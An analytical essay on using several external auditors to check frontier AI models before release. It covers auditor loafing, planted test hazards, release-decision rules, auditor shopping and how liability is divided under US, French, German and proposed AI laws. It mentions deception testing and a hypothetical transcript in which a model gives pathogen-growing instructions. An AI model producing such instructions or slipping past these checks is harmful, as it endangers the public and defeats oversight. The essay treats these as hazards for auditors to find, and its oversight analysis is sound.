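Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous medicine. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison in which errors fell 29%, from 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one check to 2.12 with two, though its researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. A systematic review described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence that two checks work better than one.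 Most of the studies hadn't established whether the second check was independent.

A second check is often not independent, or is barely carried out. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* attributes lapses to interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. The review also warns that a record of a double-check doesn't prove that two people checked independently. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. Similarly, a second auditor's signature on a report may not show that the auditor checked the model independently.

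### Sagan's extra guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Guards may shirk because they count on each other. Each new guard is also another person who might help a thief, and managers who feel better protected may take greater risks.

Adding auditors could increase the risk of a leak. If each auditor had a 2% chance of leaking a model's secrets, four would have a 7.8% chance of at least one leak. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, though they could also use this risk as an excuse.

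The risk that the developer becomes careless may be more serious. Suppose that 20% of models contain a hazard when they reach the auditors. A single auditor misses 40% of hazards, so 8% of models are released with a hazard. Three auditors with the common cause from the earlier example miss 21.25%, which lowers the figure to 4.25%. But if the developer relies on the auditors and cuts its own testing, so that 40% of models reach them with a hazard, the figure rises to 8.5%, slightly worse than with a single auditor and the original testing. Sagan's argument doesn't show that this will happen, but it is a good reason to check whether a developer does less of its own testing after outside auditors arrive.

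### Ways to keep auditors searching

Giving each auditor a named scope addresses two of the causes of loafing, because everyone knows who was responsible for each part and nobody duplicates the work. It also solves the volunteer's dilemma by choosing the volunteer in advance. However, it removes redundancy. For the worst hazards, a developer could assign two auditors to the same question and have each publish its own answer, so that each knows the other might expose its mistakes.

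Mutual review makes it harder for an auditor to hide a lack of effort, but only if somebody enforces the review. A Danish guidance note of 1995 recommended that both firms take part in every phase of an audit, including cross-review, but set no minimum for either. Lopsided audits still became common. France banned joint auditors from the same firm in 1993, after a report found that the two auditors belonged to one network at a fifth of the 100 largest companies. It later required firms to balance and review their work, and its regulator inspects their files. The regulator considers the vast majority of joint audits balanced and effective, though it is partly judging its own work. In 2011, France's financial markets authority still found some very uneven splits of fees.

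Cymek's experiments suggest that reviewers should do their own search before they see anyone else's results. This would preserve most of the value of review, because the second auditor could still correct the first afterwards.

Planted test hazards measure effort by its results. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of bags because people who search for something very rare tend to miss it when it appears. The extra targets are meant to improve the detection of real threats. The behaviours planted in AuditBench measured what an auditor was able to find, and a similar method could show whether a hired auditor was trying.

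An outside body would have to plant a fair number of hazards to tell careful auditors from lazy ones. Suppose a careful auditor finds each planted hazard with probability 0.6, and a lazy one, which stops after about 117 of its 300 hours, finds each with probability 0.3. If the body plants ten hazards and questions any auditor that finds three or fewer, it will wrongly suspect a careful auditor 5% of the time and catch a lazy one 65% of the time. If it plants 20 and questions any auditor that finds eight or fewer, those rates become 6% and 89%.

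Few audits could include 20 specially trained models, but planting suspicious transcripts among thousands of real ones would take little effort. The planted transcripts must look real, or auditors will learn to spot them instead of finding hazards. The developer shouldn't be the only one who knows which transcripts are planted, because it could then dismiss a real discovery as a plant or choose plants that make a troublesome auditor look incompetent. Whoever plants the transcripts has to disclose them before the auditor writes its conclusions.

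Auditors might also work harder if they didn't know how many others were searching. Hillenbrand and Winter tested this with 438 people in a volunteer's dilemma. Participants who knew their group had three members volunteered 41% of the time. The rate was 53% among those told it could have two, three or four members, and 61% among those told it could have one, three or five.

More volunteering didn't always mean fewer failures. At these rates, nobody would volunteer in 20.5% of groups of three. That falls to 12.5% when the group may have two, three or four members, but only to 15.3% when it may have one, three or five, because nobody else can step in if a person who is alone refuses. Uncertainty about numbers makes people try harder partly because they really might be alone. A developer with four auditors would be deceiving them if it let each believe it might be the only one.

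Secrecy would also stop auditors from choosing different methods, which can matter more than extra hours. In any case, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced their auditors.

### A full duty that nobody can observe

Suppose Alpha's contract requires it to search as if no other auditor existed, but nobody can tell whether it does. If Alpha cares only about its costs and the chance of a discovery, the clause won't change how much it searches. Another hour of searching costs the same as before, and it still adds little to that chance if Beta will probably find the hazard anyway.

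People care about what they ought to do. In Hillenbrand and Winter's experiment, participants who thought a higher rate of volunteering was appropriate volunteered more. Participants' stated motives were also a far better predictor of their choices than whether they knew the size of their group. But they reported these views and motives after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. The experiment also didn't test whether telling people about a duty changes their behaviour.

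Even a sincere auditor may not notice that it is doing less. The students who inspected boards after the robot uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high, but they seem to have paid less attention to what they saw. Under a duty defined by hours worked or transcripts opened, their search would have counted as complete. AI agents leave a fuller record, so another auditor can see which questions they asked and which evidence they never opened. But the record doesn't show whether an agent understood the files it opened.

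A stated duty is more useful if somebody occasionally tests it. Suppose an outside team repeats a randomly chosen tenth of Alpha's work and finds any hazard there with probability 0.6. A hazard that Alpha missed then has a 6% chance of being exposed. If Beta has reduced the value of Alpha's search from *b* to 0.4*b*, and Alpha doesn't mind if Beta finds hazards it missed, the penalty for an exposed miss would have to be 10*b* to give Alpha the same incentive to search as it would have alone. Losing future contracts or facing legal liability might be a large enough penalty. It would have to apply only to misses caused by careless work.

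## How separate findings become one release decision

Auditors can search as hard as they should and still protect nobody if the developer releases the model regardless of what they find. Most of the calculations so far are based on the assumption that one auditor's finding is enough to make the developer act. They also leave out false alarms, which matter once an auditor's objection can delay a release.

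### One objection, two or three

Suppose three auditors each examine the whole model independently. Each finds a real hazard with probability 0.6 and wrongly reports one in a safe model with probability 0.1. The last two columns of the table show each decision rule's results for 1,000 models, 200 of which contain a hazard.

| What stops a release | Hazards caught | Safe models stopped | Hazardous models released | Safe models stopped, out of 800 |
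|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only auditor objects | 60% | 10% | 80 | 80 |
| Any one of three objects | 93.6% | 27.1% | 13 | 217 |
| At least two of three object | 64.8% | 2.8% | 70 | 22 |
| All three object | 21.6% | 0.1% | 157 | 1 |

If two of the three auditors must agree, the developer catches a hazard when exactly two find it (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432) or when all three do (0.6³ = 0.216). The total, 0.648, is barely higher than the 0.6 that one auditor would achieve alone, so nearly all the benefit of adding auditors is in preventing false alarms.

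Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the same trade-off in organisations that approve projects. In what they call a polyarchy, two firms consider a project and it goes ahead if either approves. In a hierarchy, two bureaus must both approve it. If each approves a given project with probability *p*, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 2*p* − *p*² and the hierarchy with probability *p*². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Letting any one auditor stop a model's release creates a hierarchy, because every auditor has to approve.

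Sah and Stiglitz show that the better structure depends on what happens to projects with mixed reviews. In the example, exactly one auditor objects to 252 of the 1,000 models, and 58 of those (23%) contain a hazard. Releasing them is about as risky as releasing unaudited models, 20% of which contain a hazard, because two clean reports almost cancel one objection. Stopping them all is worthwhile if releasing a hazardous model does more than 3.4 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, which it surely does if the hazard could kill people.

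For milder faults, such as a tendency to flatter users, requiring two objections may be better. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended their analysis to committees and asked how much consensus they should require. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that either extreme structure is usually inefficient. With the numbers above, though, the extreme rule is right for the most serious hazards.

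Requiring agreement also wastes the benefit of different methods. In the earlier example of two auditors with opposite strengths, at least one finds a hazard 93% of the time, compared with 75% for two auditors with the same method. But both find it only 27% of the time, compared with 45% for the similar pair. A developer who acts only on confirmed findings would therefore act on more hazards by hiring two auditors who use the same method. If the auditors have divided the model between them, they cannot confirm each other's findings because each has examined a different part.

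These figures assume that the decision rule doesn't affect how readily auditors object, but Sah and Stiglitz found that it can. When people choose their own standards, those in a hierarchy approve projects more easily because they know somebody else will check. An auditor with a veto might likewise let a doubtful model through and leave the objection to a colleague.

Real auditors also rarely give a plain yes or no. A supporter of release could count METR's November review as approval because METR judged the risk low, while an opponent could count the same review as an objection by pointing to the early warning threshold. Cotra notes that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. The developer and its auditors should therefore agree, before the results come in, on what counts as an objection.

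### Where a finding can get lost

Sah and Stiglitz also point out that vetoes require more communication than approvals. A firm that approves a project can start it, but a veto has no effect until the other firms hear about it.

Suppose a finding must pass through four steps to reach the release decision, and it gets through each with probability 0.9. It then reaches the decision 66% of the time. If a failure at any step blocks every auditor's finding, three auditors with a combined 93.6% chance of discovery prevent only 61% of hazardous releases, about as many as one auditor whose findings always reach the decision. If each auditor's finding is lost independently, the three prevent 78%.

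A finding can be lost before a person sees it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face breach, wrote that their AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. If an agent leaves a worrying transcript out of its summary, the auditor may never know there was something to report.

An auditor may also see a hazard but leave it out of the report because it belongs to another question. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as problems emerge. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which people draw conclusions about a whole system from examining one component. A hazard outside every auditor's scope can be missed in this way even if each report is correct about its own part.

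Redactions mostly affect who else can pressure the developer, which has already seen the material it removes. In November, the British parliament's business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on AI research at the company. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information because they were commercially sensitive. The committee therefore can't judge whether Anthropic responded adequately to the redacted evidence.

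Delay can be just as damaging. METR published its conclusion about the early warning threshold almost four months after 15 July, the date it applied to. The conclusion could still influence decisions about later models, but it came too late for any decision that Anthropic made in July. If auditors save all their findings for a final report, they hold each one for an average of three weeks in a six-week assessment, or two months in a four-month one, before the developer starts checking the text for secrets.

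Once the auditors have reported, the developer may rely on the report it likes best. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, include outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. OpenAI also describes outside evaluations as a supplement to its own evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks.

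A developer whose model contains a hazard has a 78.4% chance of receiving at least one clean report from three auditors, and a 92.2% chance from five. If the developer can cite whichever report it prefers, it needs only one approval, so each additional auditor makes the public less safe. The remedy is to publish the list of auditors before they start and all their conclusions afterwards. A joint statement would also work if it had to record any disagreement, as French joint auditors' reports must.

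Even a developer that hides nothing may give each report to a different team. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September. Under the accord, an independent committee of each company's board receives the reports of internal and external auditors. The committee should therefore see all the reports, but whether its members can connect an odd result in one with a logging failure in another depends on their expertise and on how much detail they get.

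### Choosing the kinder assessor

A developer can avoid an unfavourable report, rather than hide it, by choosing an auditor who won't write one. Banks did this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate how safe each package was. The policy researcher Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competing agency. Many packages received top ratings that didn't match their risks.

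Government certification of the rating agencies didn't help. In an opinion piece against a proposed market in licensed AI auditors, Scholl argues that it would have made no sense for the agencies to behave differently. An agency that did would have lost business at once, while penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Buyers of AI might not correct this either. A building's buyer wants it to meet a strict fire code, but a customer may welcome a lightly checked AI model if strangers would bear most of the harm.

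OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their own auditors, and experts told Reuters that this was a concern. Some of these auditors have a financial reason to please the company they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership began in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

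Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. So the comparison with rating agencies fits METR less well. But an evaluator that loses its access can no longer do its main work, so a developer could pressure it without mentioning money.

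Giving every auditor a veto would increase the temptation to choose lenient ones. If three auditors each independently have a 20% chance of finding a hazard, together they catch 48.8% of hazards, even when any one of them can stop the release. A single good auditor who catches 60% would do better.

One remedy proposed for the rating agencies was to assign them at random. Scholl notes that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make licensed AI auditors improve. Random assignment would also require interchangeable auditors, but Goodfire's analysis of a model's internals can't replace METR's search of a training run. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop for an auditor who accepts weaker ones. Standard terms would be easier to introduce, but a developer could still choose the auditor who searches least carefully.

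### What an auditor owes outside its scope

Suppose Beta's job is to review a developer's tests for deception. While reading transcripts, it finds one where the model seems to give a user working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Beta has no biologists and no mandate to examine biological risk.

Beta should pass the transcript on. Reporting what it saw takes perhaps an hour, and the person who could recognise the danger may otherwise never open that file. Beta doesn't have to investigate, since its agreement gives it neither the time nor the access. Confidentiality doesn't prevent it from telling the developer, which already owns the transcript. Beta should describe what it saw, where it saw it, and what it hasn't checked, and let a specialist judge it, because AI auditors in one experiment often reported an earlier agent's false alarm as their own finding.

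Beta should send the message to its usual contact and also to somebody who can delay the release, since the usual contact may not have that authority. If another auditor covers biological risk, the developer should forward the transcript or let Beta do so. If nobody responds, Beta should go to the board committee. The agreement should let Beta inform a government body such as CAISI or UK AISI if the company still ignores a danger to the public.

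How quickly Beta must act depends on how soon the hazard could do harm. If people are already using the model, or a release is days away, Beta should report the hazard the same day. Otherwise a week seems reasonable, provided the message arrives before the next decision to release the model or expand its use. Beta's own report should then mention that it raised a matter outside its scope and whether the developer resolved it.

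Following up auditors' observations can take less time per hazard found than full searches, even if, as developers may object, most of the observations are trivial. Suppose only one observation in twenty is a real hazard, and a specialist needs eight hours to check each observation. The developer then spends 160 hours for every hazard it finds. With the earlier figures, full searches take 300 / (0.2 × 0.6) = 2,500 hours per hazard found. If only one observation in a hundred were real, follow-up would take 800 hours per hazard, which is still less than a third as long.

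A developer might also fear that auditors would use this duty as an excuse to search everywhere. The agreement can prevent that by limiting the duty to what an auditor comes across while doing its assigned work.

### Who can stop a release now

No current arrangement gives an outside auditor of OpenAI or Anthropic the power to stop a release. Transluce comes closest to having a defined route to people who might stop one. It can take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go directly to the committee. The published terms set no deadline for an answer, and they don't mention hazards that Transluce notices outside its scope. Such a hazard could still reach the committee in Transluce's complete findings, but perhaps only after the six weeks end.

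Apollo Research's right to explain its limits publicly puts some pressure on OpenAI but doesn't delay a model's release. METR's broader remit at Anthropic would cover more hazards, but Anthropic still decides what to do about the findings.

The White House accord makes each company's board committee responsible for ensuring the company fixes the problems its auditors identify, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord is voluntary, and a company could arguably comply by fixing a problem after release. It also requires less than some companies have promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's four assessments plausibly satisfy the accord, although they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

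An executive order gives the US government up to a month before release to examine the most advanced models for national security risks (Newsday, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily here too. The framework behind these reviews was still unpublished in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to release it, so outsiders couldn't check what was supposed to happen if a reviewer found a hazard.

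Developers' own policies may not require them to stop either. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that, according to the critic Nathan Calvin, Anthropic's current safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

Auditors can have influence without a veto. METR updated its published review of Anthropic's February risk report to cover changes it expected the company to make, and promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion. This kind of follow-up makes it harder for a developer to promise a correction and forget it. But the changes were to Anthropic's account of the risk, and the company had already released the model.

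A limited power to pause would be a reasonable compromise between advice and a veto. Any one auditor could delay a release for two weeks while another checked its finding. If the check confirmed 95% of real hazards and wrongly confirmed 10% of false alarms, the developer would catch 88.9% of hazards and stop 2.7% of safe models. If two auditors had to find the hazard separately, the developer would catch only 64.8% of hazards and stop 2.8% of safe models. With the pause, safe models would wait 3.8 days on average.

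The check can be this reliable because it is usually easier to confirm a working attack than to discover one. An ambiguous sign that a model is concealing something is harder to confirm. If the check confirmed only 70% of real hazards, the developer would catch 65.5%, hardly more than if it required two separate discoveries.

The pause would also have to cover the internal use that worries Apollo Research. If an auditor could delay only the launch, the model would keep running inside the company, where it might already be doing harm.

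## Legal liability when every auditor misses

Suppose a developer's three auditors all miss a hazard, the developer releases the model, and people lose $90 million. The victims will probably sue the developer first, since it built the model and chose to release it. If the developer can't pay, they may sue the auditors. Laws differ in how much of the loss each auditor would owe, and this affects how hard auditors search for hazards.

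Under joint and several liability, the victims may collect the whole $90 million from any one wrongdoer. *Fault Allocation Provisions of the PSLRA* explains that they can collect it only once but may choose who pays. A wrongdoer that pays more than its part may claim the excess from the others, which is called contribution. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer pays only the part that matches its responsibility, such as $30 million each. If one wrongdoer is bankrupt, the others cover its part under joint and several liability, but the victims lose that part under proportionate liability.

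### A full duty with a divided bill

A full duty can be combined with proportionate liability, and a fair-share duty with joint and several liability, because the duty determines whether an auditor did wrong and the liability rule determines how much a wrongdoer pays.

In the earlier case, Gamma stops after 40 of its 100 hours. If Alpha owed only a fair share, it did nothing wrong, so it pays nothing even under joint and several liability. If Alpha had a full duty and knew about the gap, a court could find it at fault too. Alpha might then owe all $90 million under joint and several liability, or perhaps a tenth of that if each auditor pays in proportion to its fault, because Gamma's neglect was worse. A law can therefore require a full search from every auditor and still divide the damages among those who fail to do one.

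The victims also have to show that the auditor owed a duty to them, not just to the developer. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that a company's auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. That case was about investors who lost money, and a court might decide differently when an AI model has injured people.

A court would then have to decide what a careful auditor could have found in the time available. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The AEF-1 standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An auditor in this position could argue that nobody would have found the hazard in four days. The victims could reply that the auditor shouldn't have accepted four days,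 though SecureBio did reduce the scope of its evaluation and disclose the lack of time.

### When skipping a search is cheaper

Suppose a proper search would cost Alpha $20 million and would certainly prevent the $90 million loss. If Alpha skips the search, the hazard has a 50% chance of causing that loss. The search is clearly worth doing, because it prevents an expected loss of $45 million, more than twice its cost.

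If Alpha is liable for the whole loss, skipping the search costs it $45 million on average, so it will search. If it is liable for only a third, skipping costs it $15 million on average, which is $5 million less than searching would.

Alpha's expected cost is $45 million only if it can't recover any of the payment from Beta and Gamma. If they also skipped the search and can afford to pay, each owes Alpha $30 million in contribution. Alpha's expected cost then falls to $15 million, the same as under the proportionate rule, and all three may skip the search because they expect to share the bill. If Beta and Gamma instead searched carefully and failed, only Alpha is at fault, and it bears the whole loss even under proportionate liability, provided the court divides the loss by fault rather than into fixed thirds. The choice of rule therefore matters most when other wrongdoers can't pay.

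A proportionate rule can also be enough if Alpha's share exceeds 20/45, or about 44%, because searching is then cheaper for Alpha than not searching. A court is more likely to assign such a share if Alpha's contract names it as the auditor responsible for the question it neglected. If all three auditors have the same scope, equal thirds are more likely.

### Auditors who can't pay

If Alpha has assets of $10 million and no insurance, it can't lose more than that. Skipping the search then costs it $5 million on average under either rule. Even under joint and several liability, searching is worthwhile for Alpha only if its assets exceed $40 million.

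Nonprofits such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio probably couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe, whereas Accenture could pay much more. If a consultancy and a nonprofit were both at fault, joint and several liability could make the consultancy pay the nonprofit's share as well as its own. The consultancy would then have good reason to check the nonprofit's work, but it might also refuse to share an audit with an organisation that couldn't pay its part, even one with the best methods.

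### The case for proportionate liability

Joint and several liability can make an auditor pay far more than its part without a trial. According to Securities Litigation Report, it pressured marginal participants in American securities cases before 1995 to settle for disproportionate amounts. Suppose Alpha is 5% responsible for the $90 million loss, so its part is $4.5 million, and nobody else can pay. If it has a 20% chance of losing at trial and owing the full amount, it would pay up to $18 million to settle, four times its part.

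Careful auditors may also leave the market. Suppose, more realistically, that a 10% chance of the loss remains after a careful search, and that a court wrongly blames the auditor in one in five such cases. The auditor then has a 2% chance of having to pay, which costs it an average of $1.8 million if it is liable for the whole loss and $0.6 million if it is liable for a third. If it expects to make $1 million on the audit before these costs, it will accept the job only if its liability is limited to a third.

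Insurance could spread this risk, but joint and several liability makes the risk harder to price. An insurer would have to estimate how careful Alpha will be and whether the other auditors will be careless or bankrupt. Insurance also weakens Alpha's incentive to search. If the insurer pays the whole claim for a fixed premium, Alpha loses nothing by skipping the search. To restore the incentive, the insurer would have to leave Alpha with more than $40 million of the loss or inspect Alpha's work.

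Governments may also hesitate to punish auditors if few remain. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, whose accounts it had audited, collapsed. Scholl notes that governments have since chosen not to put large accounting firms out of business. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000, which is too little to persuade an auditor to do a $20 million search.

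These are good reasons not to make every auditor answer for an unlimited loss, but a law can avoid that without dividing the loss into thirds. Suppose it capped each auditor's liability at $45 million. Skipping the search would then cost Alpha $22.5 million on average, so Alpha would still search. A careful auditor would expect to pay $0.9 million, so it could still make a small profit. The victims would bear any losses the auditors and the developer didn't pay.

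### How three countries treat company auditors

The U.S. *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* largely replaced joint and several liability in securities fraud cases. A defendant is now liable for the whole loss only if the court finds that it broke the law knowingly. Otherwise, it pays the share of the loss that the court attributes to it.

If some defendants can't pay, the Act can require each of the others to pay up to 50% more than its own share to cover the shortfall. The others are liable for the whole shortfall to investors with a net worth below $200,000 who lost more than a tenth of that net worth. In the main example, if Beta and Gamma were bankrupt, Alpha would pay at most $45 million to investors outside that group, compared with $30 million under a purely proportionate rule and $90 million under joint and several liability.

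The older rule still applies to auditors when a company sells new securities with a false registration statement. Section 11 of the US Securities Act, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, makes those responsible jointly and severally liable. They may claim contribution from one another, except that someone guilty of fraudulent misrepresentation can't claim it from someone who wasn't. An accountant is liable only for the part of the statement it certified, but it can be held liable for the whole of the resulting loss.

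In France, auditors are liable to the company and to outsiders for harm caused by their own faults and negligence. If two joint auditors were both at fault and contributed to the same loss, a court can make either pay for all of it and then divide the amount between them. Because each firm must review the other's work, a careless review can itself be a fault. A firm that reviewed carefully can defend itself even if the other firm tested badly.

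Germany combines joint and several liability with a cap. Section 323 of its Commercial Code limits damages for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company to €16 million, however many people took part. The cap doesn't apply to intentional breaches or, for listed companies, to gross negligence. A €16 million limit would be too low to make the search in the example worthwhile, but an auditor who knowingly skipped a necessary search would probably lose the cap's protection.

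### What the AI texts require

Five recent texts deal with outside auditors of AI, and none of them divides damages among several auditors.

| Text | Outside auditors required | Auditor's duty | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, a law | None | Meet criteria that a state agency will set | An audit is evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it |
| California AB 1405, a law | None | Follow recognised standards and disclose gaps | No rule on damages |
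| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | One a year, plus a licensed organisation for the largest developers | Check compliance; judge whether safeguards are adequate | Near-total immunity for the licensed organisation |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | External evaluators, with exemptions | Test for systemic risks | No rule for dividing damages |
| White House accord, voluntary | One | Assess whether the developer's controls work | None |

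### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations, which are auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one.

An earlier version of SB 813 contained a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet a stated condition. If a state-approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victims proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. Failing to meet a standard doesn't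 by itself create liability.

Dropping the presumption was sensible, especially where a developer has several auditors, because one certificate, even from the most lenient auditor, would have earned the protection. The final law lets a court consider all the reports, including what each auditor didn't examine.

From January 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) allows only registered auditors to check the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, so an organisation that helped a developer build a safeguard couldn't audit it. The auditor's report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. These records would help a court tell whether an auditor neglected a hazard or had no way to find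 it.

An auditor who breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. California's general law still governs damages. Under that law, each of several wrongdoers can usually be made to pay all of a victim's financial losses (joint and several liability), but only its own share for harms such as pain and suffering.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter recommending that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Neither law requires this. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations that commission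 an assessment to meet a legal requirement tend to do only the minimum.

### Responsibility without damages in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. None of OpenAI's four assessors checks this. Six members from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

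Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including during internal use, and report at least every six months. The bill doesn't require a second licensed organisation, but a Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment to reproduce the first organisation's findings.

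The licensed organisation would act much like a lead auditor. It could hire specialists as subcontractors but would remain "fully responsible" for the assessment, and its lead partner would certify that the report left out nothing important. But it would owe this responsibility to the regulator, not to victims. If a catastrophic risk it had assessed caused harm, victims could sue it only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. People who lost only property could recover nothing from it, even if it had acted deliberately. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, mentions the responsibility for subcontractors but not the immunity.

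The immunity doesn't cover the developer or the yearly compliance auditor, and it is unclear whether it would cover a subcontractor without its own licence. In states with joint and several liability, victims might therefore sue a small specialist for a loss that the immune organisation mostly caused, and the specialist probably couldn't recover any money from that organisation.

In the incentive example, the immunity would reduce the licensed organisation's expected liability for a careless miss to zero, so its incentive to search would have to come from the threat of losing its licence. The regulator would have to revoke the licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer was to blame for not making them. If skipping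 the search gave a 50% chance of revocation, searching would be worthwhile only if the licence were worth more than $40 million.

Revocation wouldn't depend on carelessness, though. With the earlier figures, even a careful auditor misses a hazard in 8% of the models it audits, so after ten models there is a 57% chance that it has missed at least one. Not all of these hazards would come to light or make the safeguards inadequate, but a careful organisation could still lose its licence through bad luck. The rule would also encourage organisations to protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice. Revoking a licence only for careless work would avoid both problems, but the regulator would then have to examine how the organisation had searched.

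The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit requirements on developers. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the bill's sponsors had in mind laws such as Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. California's two new laws might survive, because SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 regulates the auditors.

### Voluntary commitments in Europe and Washington

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, but the Code sets no minimum number of evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer may skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if the developer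 can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

The first exemption lets a developer rely on an earlier evaluation of a different model, so a hazard that the earlier evaluators missed could go undetected again. Under strict liability, the threat of lawsuits could drive evaluators out of the market, which would make it easier for developers to claim the second exemption on the grounds that nobody qualified was available.

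The Code doesn't settle who would compensate victims. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software, makes companies responsible for the same defective product jointly and severally liable for the harm. It applies to manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. These wouldn't normally include an outside evaluator, so victims would have to sue it under national law.

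The White House accord asks each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (reproduced in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). On 3 December, the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract, even if no one had yet examined a model.

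President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or detailed standards for what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center said in NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers would reduce the risks.

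The accord also leaves developers and auditors free to decide by contract who pays. A developer could promise to cover any damages its auditor owes, which would make it easier for small nonprofits to take part. But if the developer could afford to keep that promise, the auditor would no longer risk paying damages itself for skipping the $20 million search. In company auditing, the SEC treats such a promise from a client as a threat to the auditor's independence.
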